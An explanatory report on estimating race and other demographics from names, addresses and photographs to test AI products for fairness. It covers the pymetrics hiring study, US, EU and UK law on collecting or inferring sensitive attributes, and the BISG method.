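# Estimating people's demographics to test AI products for fairness, and the trust this requires

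## Why fairness tests need demographic data that companies often lack

A fairness test of an AI product compares how the product performs for different groups of people, such as older and younger users, or Black and White job applicants. The tester has to know who belongs to which group, and companies often do not. Many never ask their users about race, religion or disability, and when they do ask, most people may leave the question blank. Some companies therefore estimate a person's group from a name, an address or a photograph, then use the estimates to look for bias in their products. This raises questions about how good the estimates are and whether people have reason to trust the organisation that makes them.

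Sensitive attributes are personal characteristics, such as race, religion and disability, whose disclosure or misuse can harm people. A group label is a stated or estimated record of which group a person belongs to. The usual way to look for bias with these labels is disaggregated evaluation, which measures a system's performance separately for each group instead of only on average.

An average error rate can hide a large difference between groups. In an invented example, a speech recogniser, which is software that turns speech into text, gets 6% of words wrong for 90% of its users and 12% wrong for the other 10%, who perhaps share an accent. If everyone speaks about the same amount, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 12% = 6.6%. The overall rate would also be 6.6% if every user had that error rate, or if the two groups had rates of 5% and 21%, so a developer who sees only the average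 cannot tell these cases apart. The gap, meaning the difference between the two groups' error rates, is six percentage points here, and nobody can calculate it without group labels. The average can even improve while the gap widens. If an update lowers the majority's error rate to 5% but raises the minority's to 14%, the overall rate falls to 5.9%, and a developer who sees only that improvement will probably release the update.

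Deleting race from a model's inputs, as people new to the subject often suggest, may not make it fair. The speech recogniser never had race as an input, and may have learned from too few recordings of people with that accent. In other products, the remaining inputs carry much of the same information. If a lender in a segregated city drops race from its credit model but keeps the postcode, the model can still use much of the information that race provided. Deletion also doesn't reveal a gap. If the lender erases race from its records altogether, it loses the column it needs to check whether the model treats groups differently. It can instead keep that column for testing and withhold it from the model.

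### What to measure

The right number to compare across groups depends on the harm. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, lists questions a tester might ask. Does an employer hire applicants of color at similar rates to white applicants? Does a plagiarism detector wrongly flag students whose second language is English more often than others? Does a face-recognition identity check lock out more Black users?

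The measure for the hiring question is the selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome, such as a recommendation for interview. Calculating it doesn't require judging who deserved that outcome. The measure for the plagiarism question is the false positive rate, the share of innocent students whom the detector flags. Calculating this requires knowing who copied, which is often the harder thing to find out. The identity check question is about quality of service, or how well the product works for each group. The natural measure of quality is the share of genuine users who get through an identity check, or the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong.

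These measures can give different results for the same product. Suppose a plagiarism detector flags 10 of 100 essays by native English speakers and 10 of 100 by second-language speakers. A tester who compared only these rates would pass the detector, because they are equal. But suppose 8 of the native speakers and 2 of the second-language speakers had copied, and the detector flagged all of them. It then also flagged 2 of the 92 native speakers who had not copied, about 2%, and 8 of the 98 second-language speakers who had not, about 8%.

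All of these measures are rates, so the tester needs to know the size of each group as well as the number of bad outcomes in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) illustrates this with heart disease. In 2023, the age-adjusted death rate from heart disease was 21% higher for Black Americans than for White Americans, even though it killed around 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 White Americans. Similarly, a company that receives many complaints from one group of users can't calculate that group's complaint rate without knowing how many such users it has.

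### What to compare: four million job applications

Even when testers have demographic labels and a fairness measure, the result can depend on which decisions they group together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this from the records of pymetrics, a company that sells screening software to employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

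Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. Employers are likely to reject the rest without a human looking at them.

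Race in this dataset is self-reported, and only 40.2% of applicants reported it, in part because each employer decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data. The researchers did not estimate the missing answers, and they had no applicant names to estimate them from.

To decide whether a position disadvantaged a group, they followed the guidance of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The guidance sets two conditions for "adverse impact". First, the impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, has to fall below 0.8. This is the "four-fifths rule". Second, the difference has to be too large to put down to chance. With selection rates s₁ and s₂, group sizes n₁ and n₂, and p as the selection rate of both groups together, the test statistic is

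z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

and its size has to reach 1.96. Suppose a model recommends 30 of 50 applicants from one group and 23 of 50 from another. The impact ratio is 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule, but z is only 1.4, so the position passes. With 300 of 500 against 230 of 500 the ratio is the same and z is 4.4. A tester with few labels can therefore miss a gap that is really there.

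Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all applications and found no difference in selection rates large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues pooled the data and got the same result, then tested each position separately. Some positions will fail by chance across hundreds of tests, so their main results use a statistical correction that holds the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%.

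| Group | Selection rate, all applications pooled | Impact ratio, pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | The same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants drew 25.87% of all applications that Black applicants submitted, or 39,986 applications. For Asian applicants the share was 14.74%, or 115,317 applications. Had the models recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group in those positions, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have gone forward. (The researchers' own plain-language summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the first figure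 as 26% of Black applicants. In the paper it is a share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position is higher, at 30.70%.)

A pooled figure can look fine even when many positions do not, because disparities in opposite directions can cancel out. The summary gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each job. The tool recommends 80 Black and 50 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 Black and 60 White applicants for the finance job. Across both jobs, it recommends 110 of 200 applicants in each group, an impact ratio of 1, but the ratio for finance alone is 0.5.

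Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reported for Fortune that the researchers did not dispute the vendor's arithmetic, only the question it had asked. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The researchers' argument is stronger, because US guidelines call for checking for discrimination job by job, and more favorable results for warehouse jobs don't help a person turned down for a finance job.

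Testing each position separately requires many labels, though. The researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and the calculation for Black applicants covered only 772 of the 1,746 positions. They expect their figures to understate total adverse impact, which seems right for the number of people affected. It is less clear whether the percentages are understated, since applicants who reported their race may differ from the 60% who did not.

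The study is also good evidence that deleting race from a model's inputs does not reliably prevent adverse impact. The games contain no overt demographic information, and pymetrics aims to remove bias from each model it produces, but adverse impact still appeared. That does not make the models unlawful, and the researchers do not claim it does. They had no independent measure of which applicants would have done the job well, and did not know whom the employers finally hired.

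The four-fifths rule is losing official support. It is part of federal guidelines from 1978, which the government's personnel office has removed for federal hiring, according to *Trump admin's push to scrap DEI in federal government takes landmark step* (Miller and McDonald, 2026). The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its own decades-old hiring guidelines for review, Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Testers can still compute an impact ratio even if the guidelines are withdrawn, but the 0.8 threshold has always been a convention.

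### Who defines the groups

The racial categories that pymetrics offered its applicants came from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets standards for federal statistics. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), OMB's original 1977 standard had four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and recorded Hispanic origin separately. The 1997 revision split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two. The current standard, OMB (2024), merges race and ethnicity into one question and lets people select as many categories as they like. It has seven minimum categories: the five races from 1997 (White, Black, Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander), Hispanic or Latino, and a new category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin. The standard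 describes the categories as "socio-political constructs", not biological definitions of race.

The choice of categories affects what a test can find. Before 2024 the standard counted people of Lebanese or Iranian descent as White. If a face-recognition system worked badly for them, its errors on them would be hidden in the White average, just as the errors on the minority were hidden in the 6.6%. The categories also fit poorly outside the United States. Many of the pymetrics applicants lived in India, Britain or Australia, but had to choose from American categories or tick "Other".

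Federal agencies are adopting the new categories slowly, if at all. OMB (2025) moved the final date for adopting them from March to September 2029, and OMB (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. The Census Bureau has since dropped a plan to improve its own collection of race and ethnicity data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*. The Trump administration has also proposed that the census stop asking about race, according to Wang (2026), in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*. This matters to companies too, because the main method of estimating race from names and addresses relies on census tables. If the 2030 census does not ask about race, those tables will go out of date and nothing comparable will replace them.

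A person's demographic category can also depend on who assigns it. Self-identified race is the race a person reports, while perceived race is the race others would assign on seeing a name or photograph. Federal policy has moved towards self-identification. The 1977 standard assigned people of mixed background to the category that best matched how their community saw them. The 1997 version made self-identification the preferred method, except where an observer's judgement was more practical. The 2024 version calls for self-report wherever possible, and otherwise allows an answer from someone who knows the person, a match to existing records, or an observer's best judgement.

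Whether a fairness test should use perceived or self-identified demographics depends on how the harm comes about. A recruiter who rejects an application after reading the name is reacting to perceived race, regardless of how the applicant identifies. The pymetrics models had no access to names or faces, so self-identified race was the sensible choice for testing them. This difference makes the two kinds of study hard to compare. Bommasani and colleagues set their figure of 10.62% of positions beside a well-known experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 made-up applications to large US firms and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The experiment measured reactions to names, while the pymetrics figure concerns people who identify as Black. Bogen recommends stating clearly whether a characteristic is perceived or actual, which is easy and would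 prevent much confusion.

Most work on estimation concerns race, and its methods don't necessarily work for other attributes. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that anyone who applies a method built for one attribute to another should explicitly justify it. Old records go wrong in different ways for each attribute, because age changes predictably, gender changes unpredictably, and race usually stays the same but depends on context. American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender, so an address can help to estimate race but is close to useless for gender. Among people whom the standard categories leave out, a tester might reasonably count multiracial people within another racial group or separately, but counting non-binary people as "men" or "women" contradicts what "non-binary" means.

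### Harm without labels, and harm with them

Researchers were estimating race from indirect information before the current concern with AI. Health researchers developed Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group from their surname and place of residence, to study disparities in health care. Lending analysts then used it to look for discrimination among borrowers. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how technology companies later began estimating race too. Meta used BISG to measure whether its system delivered advertisements fairly, and LinkedIn, where Osoba and colleagues work, uses it to test how it ranks members and content. Airbnb had an outside party estimate race by other means to check whether hosts accepted guests of different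 races at the same rate.

Companies often lack data on their users' race because the subject is legally sensitive and culturally charged. Many platforms have never asked about it, and those that do get few answers. At LinkedIn, about 6% of US members have responded. A company that decides not to collect this data has none to leak, but it also has no way of learning that its product fails some of its users. The pymetrics models had been running for years before anyone outside the company could examine them for each position, and that was possible only because a minority of applicants had answered a question about race.

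Collecting or estimating demographic labels also creates risks. Osoba and colleagues name four: someone could identify individuals from results meant to be aggregate, the company could face exposure under anti-discrimination law, users could lose trust in the company, and the data could be used for purposes other than the one it was collected for, which is known as function creep. In their view, these risks fall hardest on the people the test is supposed to protect, and grow with the amount of data and the time the company keeps it. Bogen adds the risks of misrepresenting who people are and of increasing surveillance of groups that are already watched too much. These risks are plausible because governments and others have used demographic records against the people in them before.

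Bogen argues that a company without demographic data should still test for fairness, but may not collect whatever data it likes. That is sound, but it assumes the company wants to know whether its product is fair. A company that records race creates evidence that others can use against it, and one that never asks is harder to accuse. Pymetrics voluntarily gave Bommasani and colleagues the data for their paper, and they worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing such data, or from collecting demographic information at all.

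## What the law requires, permits and forbids

Before handling any data, a tester needs to know whether the law requires a test, whether the company may ask people for a sensitive attribute, whether it may estimate the attribute instead, and whether anyone could use the result against the company. The answers vary by country and industry. American lenders generally may not ask a car buyer's race, but they may estimate it, and regulators have penalised lenders based on such estimates. The European Union restricts both asking and estimating, but its exception for bias tests became much wider in July 2026.

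### Unequal results without intent

US discrimination law recognises two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means a practice that looks neutral leaves one group worse off without good enough reason, whatever anyone intended. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about an employer that required high school diplomas and standardised tests. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991.

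Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) write in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that in such a case, the company must justify the practice if the gap is large enough, for example by showing that it predicts job performance. If the company succeeds, the other side can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the company refused to adopt.

Disparate impact is the main legal basis for challenging the gaps that software produces between groups, because software has no intent to prove and a model can disadvantage a group without having race as an input. The same doctrine makes fairness tests legally delicate, because a plaintiff would first have to show the gap that the tester computes.

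### Lenders: barred from asking, judged on estimates

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating by race. Regulation B, the rule that implements it, generally bars them from asking about race for any loan except a mortgage, on the theory that lenders can't act on what they don't know. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes these rules, notes in its *Comment for 1002.5* that lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act must collect and report mortgage applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. Starting in January 2028, a rule the CFPB issued in 2026 will also require lenders to collect data on small-business loans.

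Anyone checking car loans or credit cards for fairness therefore has no record of race to use. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, see a basic tension between fairness rules and fairness tests, because the rules restrict the data that the tests need. Regulators responded by estimating race instead.

The best-known example is the Ally case. Ally bought car loans from dealers and let them add a markup to the interest rate. In 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice alleged that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers had paid higher markups than White borrowers for reasons unrelated to their creditworthiness, and ordered Ally to pay those borrowers $80 million. Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, so the CFPB estimated it from surnames and addresses. Similar actions against Honda's and Toyota's finance companies and Fifth Third Bank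 followed in 2015 and 2016.

Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called the method "junk science" in a 2015 report. A study prepared for the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, had already compared estimates with the race that mortgage applicants reported and found that the estimates tended to exaggerate gaps. Later studies found errors in both directions. In 2018 Congress repealed the CFPB's 2013 guidance on car lending. The Ally case shows that regulators can obtain a large payment using estimated race, but because Ally settled, no judge had to decide whether the estimates were good enough.

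An amendment to Regulation B, published in the Federal Register (2003), makes an exception to the ban on asking about race by allowing lenders to ask for a "self-test" of loans other than mortgages. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, the results of a voluntary self-test are privileged, which broadly means that regulators and applicants can't demand them as evidence. If the test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender has to take corrective action to keep the privilege, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.15*. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, also lets an applicant or agency ask a court to decide whether the privilege applies.

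The privilege probably does not cover the usual kind of estimation, though, in which a lender estimates race from the names and addresses in its loan files. BankersOnline, a compliance site for bankers, explains that a self-test has to produce new facts, such as answers to a survey of applicants, and that statistical analysis of existing loan files doesn't count. The lender would then need some other protection, such as lawyer-client privilege.

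### Insurance and hiring

Appel, Borden and colleagues, in *Promises and Limits of Inferring Protected-Class Data for Disparate Impact Testing*, a report on a 2023 conference, know of no rule that stops insurers from asking about race or estimating it. Insurers generally avoid holding the information anyway, because not having it gives them plausible deniability against claims of intentional discrimination. When regulators in Colorado and Washington, D.C. looked into life and car insurance, they therefore ran the estimates themselves on records that insurers submitted. The Washington regulator used its examination powers to make every car insurer in the city respond. (Appel's consultancy, ORCAA, assisted both regulators.)

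Colorado has since proposed that insurers do this work. A 2021 state law, SB21-169, makes them responsible for testing whether their use of outside consumer data, and of models built on it, discriminates unfairly. Xin and colleagues summarise the annual test that the state's insurance division drafted for life insurers in September 2023. The insurer first estimates each applicant's race with a version of BISG that adds first names. It then uses regression to check whether approvals or premiums differ by estimated race among applicants with the same type and amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If a gap is statistically significant and exceeds a set size, the insurer must find out which outside data contribute to it.

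In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, presented an alternative draft. It would give insurers more choice of estimation method and control variables, and would compare only people who received the same model output. That comparison would hide any gap that the model itself creates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model rates half of Black applicants and a quarter of White applicants as high risk, and that the insurer charges $60 a month for high risk and $40 for low. Black applicants pay $50 on average and White applicants $45. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the state's test would detect the $5 gap but the industry's would not, because everyone with the same rating pays the same price. Detecting the gap would not settle whether it is unfair. Regulators at the 2023 conference pointed out that premiums can match losses fairly accurately and still fall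 more heavily on minority customers.

New York State gives insurers more discretion. Its financial regulator's Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024 encourages insurers to measure whether their underwriting and pricing disadvantage protected groups, but does not expect them to collect more data to do so. Insurers may use group labels "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies", and the regulator prescribes no particular method.

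Employers face no ban like the one that stops lenders from asking about demographics, so pymetrics could collect race from applicants. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. Estimated demographics are unlikely to satisfy it, because the city's 2023 guidance appears to rule out inferred data and to leave auditors with what applicants reported or with test data. An employer should check the current wording before paying for an audit.

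### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has been abandoning disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to eliminate its use "to the maximum degree possible". In December 2025 the Department of Justice rescinded the disparate impact provisions of its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued two opinions that Banks and colleagues quote. The office concluded in one that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines for employers are unconstitutional because they "pressure employers to engage in race-based decisionmaking", and in the other that ECOA creates no disparate impact liability.

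The CFPB had already reached the same view of ECOA. For decades Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs* (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, 2014). On 22 April 2026 the agency deleted that test and declared that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). According to KPMG (2026), it argues that a ban on discriminating "on the basis of" race does not refer to the effects of an action. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (Husch Blackwell, 2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Consumer lawyers argue in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that it destroys the agency's enforcement of fair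 lending law.

These changes restrain federal agencies more than they protect companies. Congress wrote disparate impact liability into employment law in 1991, and an executive order or legal opinion cannot repeal it, so rejected applicants can still bring such claims. In lending, it remains unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). State law also remains in force for now, although the executive order directs agencies to explore whether federal law can override it.

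Federal regulators no longer have a reason to look for unequal results in car loans, but none of the changes the CFPB lists in its summary lifts the ban on asking applicants about race. The new rule also makes it harder to respond to unequal results, because lenders may no longer use race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

### When closing a gap may count as discrimination

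Banks and colleagues think the greater danger comes from the Supreme Court and will outlast the current administration. The Court increasingly reads the Constitution as colour-blind, meaning that using race to help a disadvantaged group is as suspect as using it to harm one. An AI system can produce unequal results without anyone considering race, but anyone who picks a different model to reduce the gap is considering it. A doctrine that condemns considering race would therefore threaten efforts to reduce unequal results without addressing the systems that produce them.

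The central precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and White candidates as a group scored higher than Black candidates. The city discarded the results and promoted no one, saying it feared a disparate impact suit. A group of White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Court held that discarding the results was unlawful disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. Justice Scalia added that disparate impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales" and predicted a "war" between that law and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

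Banks and colleagues believe that *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, brought this war closer. The case concerned a part of the Voting Rights Act in which Congress expressly told decision-makers to look at racial effects. The Court still narrowed that part towards intentional discrimination, and five weeks later it referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution". If a clear instruction from Congress couldn't justify taking race into account, the vaguer legal basis for disparate impact in other fields may not either.

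They then apply this to an employer that tests its hiring model and finds that it selects White applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants. The employer retrains the model on reweighted data, in which some examples count for more, or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. A White applicant who loses out could argue, as the firefighters did, that the employer changed the outcome because of race. If the employer does nothing about the gap, a Black applicant may sue over disparate impact. The easiest way to avoid this dilemma is never to run the test, so the doctrine discourages voluntary testing.

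There are good reasons to doubt that courts will go that far. *Callais* was about electoral maps and did not change employment or housing law. Scholars disagree about how courts would treat a retrained model. Pauline Kim argues that removing bias from a model does not classify anyone by race, while Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang expect courts to treat most fairness methods as affirmative action. The outcome in *Ricci* may also have depended on timing, because New Haven threw out the test results after candidates had spent months studying. In the same decision, the Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

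That passage gives testers a practical reason to measure and adjust a model before it decides about real applicants. It also helps testers that New Haven lost for discarding its exam results, not for comparing pass rates by race. None of these decisions makes measurement unlawful. Banks and colleagues forecast where the Court's reasoning could lead, and their forecast is more convincing about repairing gaps than about finding them. But a company that doubts it can lawfully fix a gap still has little reason to look for one.

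### The European exception for bias tests

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, so a tester can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

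The ban also covers estimates. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the ban applies to data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation, and the same logic applies to guessing ethnicity from a surname. One exception is explicit consent, which only helps with people who agree. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, added another in 2024 for providers of high-risk systems, a class that includes many tools for hiring and credit scoring. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) gives both definitions.

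The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026 and moves this exception to a new Article 4a. A company may process special categories only "exceptionally", as far as is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must still obey the GDPR, and must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic (artificially generated) or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
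- The company technically limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes.
- It strictly controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
- It does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties, or let them access it in any other way.
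- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its processing records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data could not have achieved the same aim.

The first condition requires a tester to consider invented test cases before using data on real people's ethnicity. The ban on access by other parties is awkward for a company that wants an outside specialist to estimate labels or an auditor to check them. The text does not specify whether a contractor working on the company's instructions counts as another party. The deletion rule makes repeated testing harder, because a company that corrects a bias in March and wants to check in September whether it has returned may have to obtain the labels again.

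The biggest change is that the exception now covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They can use it only for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The legislators give the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits. A music service that wanted to know whether its recommendations suit one ethnic group less well would find it harder to justify using the data.

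The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary", but legislators restored "strict necessity", as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes. The EU's data protection authorities had urged this in a January opinion (summarised in National Law Review, 2026).

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but the Omnibus postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The new Article 4a already permits these providers to test before then. It expressly does not oblige anyone else to test.

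The AI Act is a further obstacle to estimating ethnicity from photographs, because it bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion or sexual orientation. It exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired sets of images. The GDPR may also change, since a separate proposal to amend it was before the member states in April 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

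### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's ban on processing special categories of personal data when it left the EU, but it gives testers a more direct exception. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation when they need it to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment. They may not use the data to make decisions about particular individuals or in ways likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and they must stop using a person's data if that person objects in writing. The provision covers any equality monitoring, whether or not it involves AI.

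The Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, and requires public bodies to have regard to equality in what they do, which can amount to a duty to test. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had never satisfied itself that its face-recognition software was free of racial or sex bias. Private companies have no equivalent general duty. Xin and colleagues note that a 2023 government report considered using estimates where direct collection isn't feasible, and also proposed that trusted intermediaries hold the demographic data so that the company being tested never sees it.

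## Estimating race and ethnicity from names and addresses

Appel and colleagues describe BISG, which the CFPB used in its lending cases, as making one guess from a person's surname and another from their address. It then combines the two guesses using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The results are called group probabilities.

### Deriving the estimate

The surname estimate uses a national table of how people with each surname described their race and ethnicity in the census. The newest version covers the 2020 census and came out in April 2026. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), 91% of people named Garcia chose Hispanic, so an analyst who knows only that someone's surname is Garcia would start with a 0.91 probability that the person is Hispanic. Surnames are especially useful for identifying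 Hispanic people, who share relatively few of them. Their ten most common surnames cover 14.2% of the group, compared with 4.4% for White Americans, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026).

The address-based estimate uses census counts of each group in small areas, such as ZIP codes or blocks, the smallest census unit. The analyst calculates the share of each group's members who live in the area. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) reports that blocks give the best results, but ZIP codes provide most of the gain in accuracy.

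Write r for the group, s for the surname and g for the area, and read the vertical bar as "given". The chance that a random person has all three is

Pr(r, s, g) = Pr(s) × Pr(r | s) × Pr(g | r, s)

The surname table supplies Pr(r | s). The last term is the chance that someone of this group and this surname lives in this area, and the census name tables can't supply it because they are national. BISG therefore replaces it with Pr(g | r), the chance that any member of the group lives there, which comes from the area counts. This is valid only if surname and place are independent within each group. The analyst then divides by the total for all groups, and Pr(s) cancels because it appears in every term:

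Pr(r | s, g) = Pr(r | s) × Pr(g | r) / Σ Pr(r′ | s) × Pr(g | r′)

Here is an invented example with three groups.

| Group | Share of people with this surname | Members living in this area, per 100,000 of the group | Product | Group probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 2 | 1.2 | 24.5% |
| Black | 0.35 | 10 | 3.5 | 71.4% |
| Other | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.1% |

The products add up to 4.9, and dividing each product by that total gives its probability. Going by the surname alone, the person is probably White. But a Black American is five times as likely as a White American to live in this area, so with the address included, the person is more likely to be Black than White.

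The address column shows the share of each group that lives in the area, not the share of the area's residents who belong to each group. Suppose the country has 200 million White people, 40 million Black people and 90 million others. The area then has 4,000 White, 4,000 Black and 3,600 other residents, or about a third each. Multiplying the surname's shares by those proportions would give 60% White and 35% Black, which is wrong. The surname table already reflects the large number of White Americans, and this calculation counts it twice.

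The independence assumption is often false. For example, Asian Americans named Kim may be more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Koreatown in Los Angeles (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*). Relatives who share a surname also tend to live near each other, as Xin and colleagues point out. This probably matters little for the surname Kim, which is strong evidence by itself, but it matters more for a surname that several groups share, such as Lee. Most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black, according to *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026).

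When nearly everyone in an area belongs to one group, the address can outweigh almost any surname. In mock estimates by Badrinarayanan and colleagues, someone with the surname Johnson in a Puerto Rican ZIP code has an 89% probability of being Hispanic.

### Rare surnames, first names and false zeros

The surname table leaves out every name that fewer than 100 people reported. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, count 156,620 listed surnames, which cover about 90% of the population. For everyone else, the usual software replaces the missing entry with the national racial make-up. The surname then has no effect, and the estimate is the racial make-up of the person's area.

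Unlisted surnames are more common in some groups than others. In the voter files of North Carolina and Florida, 16% to 18% of Asian voters and 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters have unlisted surnames, compared with 6% to 11% of White voters. Among people with unlisted surnames, BISG was hardly better than chance at identifying Hispanic and Asian voters.

To predict the racial breakdown of rare names, Dasanaike and Imai use embeddings, which represent each name as a long list of numbers so that similar names have similar lists. They train a model on names whose breakdown is known. They trained their best version on the full names of two million voters in four Southern states other than North Carolina. For North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it cut the average error in the estimated Hispanic share of a neighbourhood from 12.2 percentage points to 3.0.

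First names can also improve the estimate. In 2018, Ioan Voicu proposed Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which multiplies each product by Pr(f | r), the share of the group with that first name. Suppose the person in the example has a first name that is four times as common among White people as in each of the other two groups. The products become 4.8, 3.5 and 0.2, and the probabilities 56%, 41% and 2%, so White is now the most likely group. When Voicu tested the method on mortgage applicants, accuracy improved most for Black applicants, the group for whom BISG was weakest.

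Voicu had to rely on first names from mortgage applications, but the 2020 census tables now list 53,616 first names by race. BIFSG also assumes that, within each racial or ethnic group, first names are independent of surname and place. Dasanaike and Imai think this assumption is likely to fail, particularly among Asian Americans, whose different ethnic groups have distinctive combinations of first name and surname.

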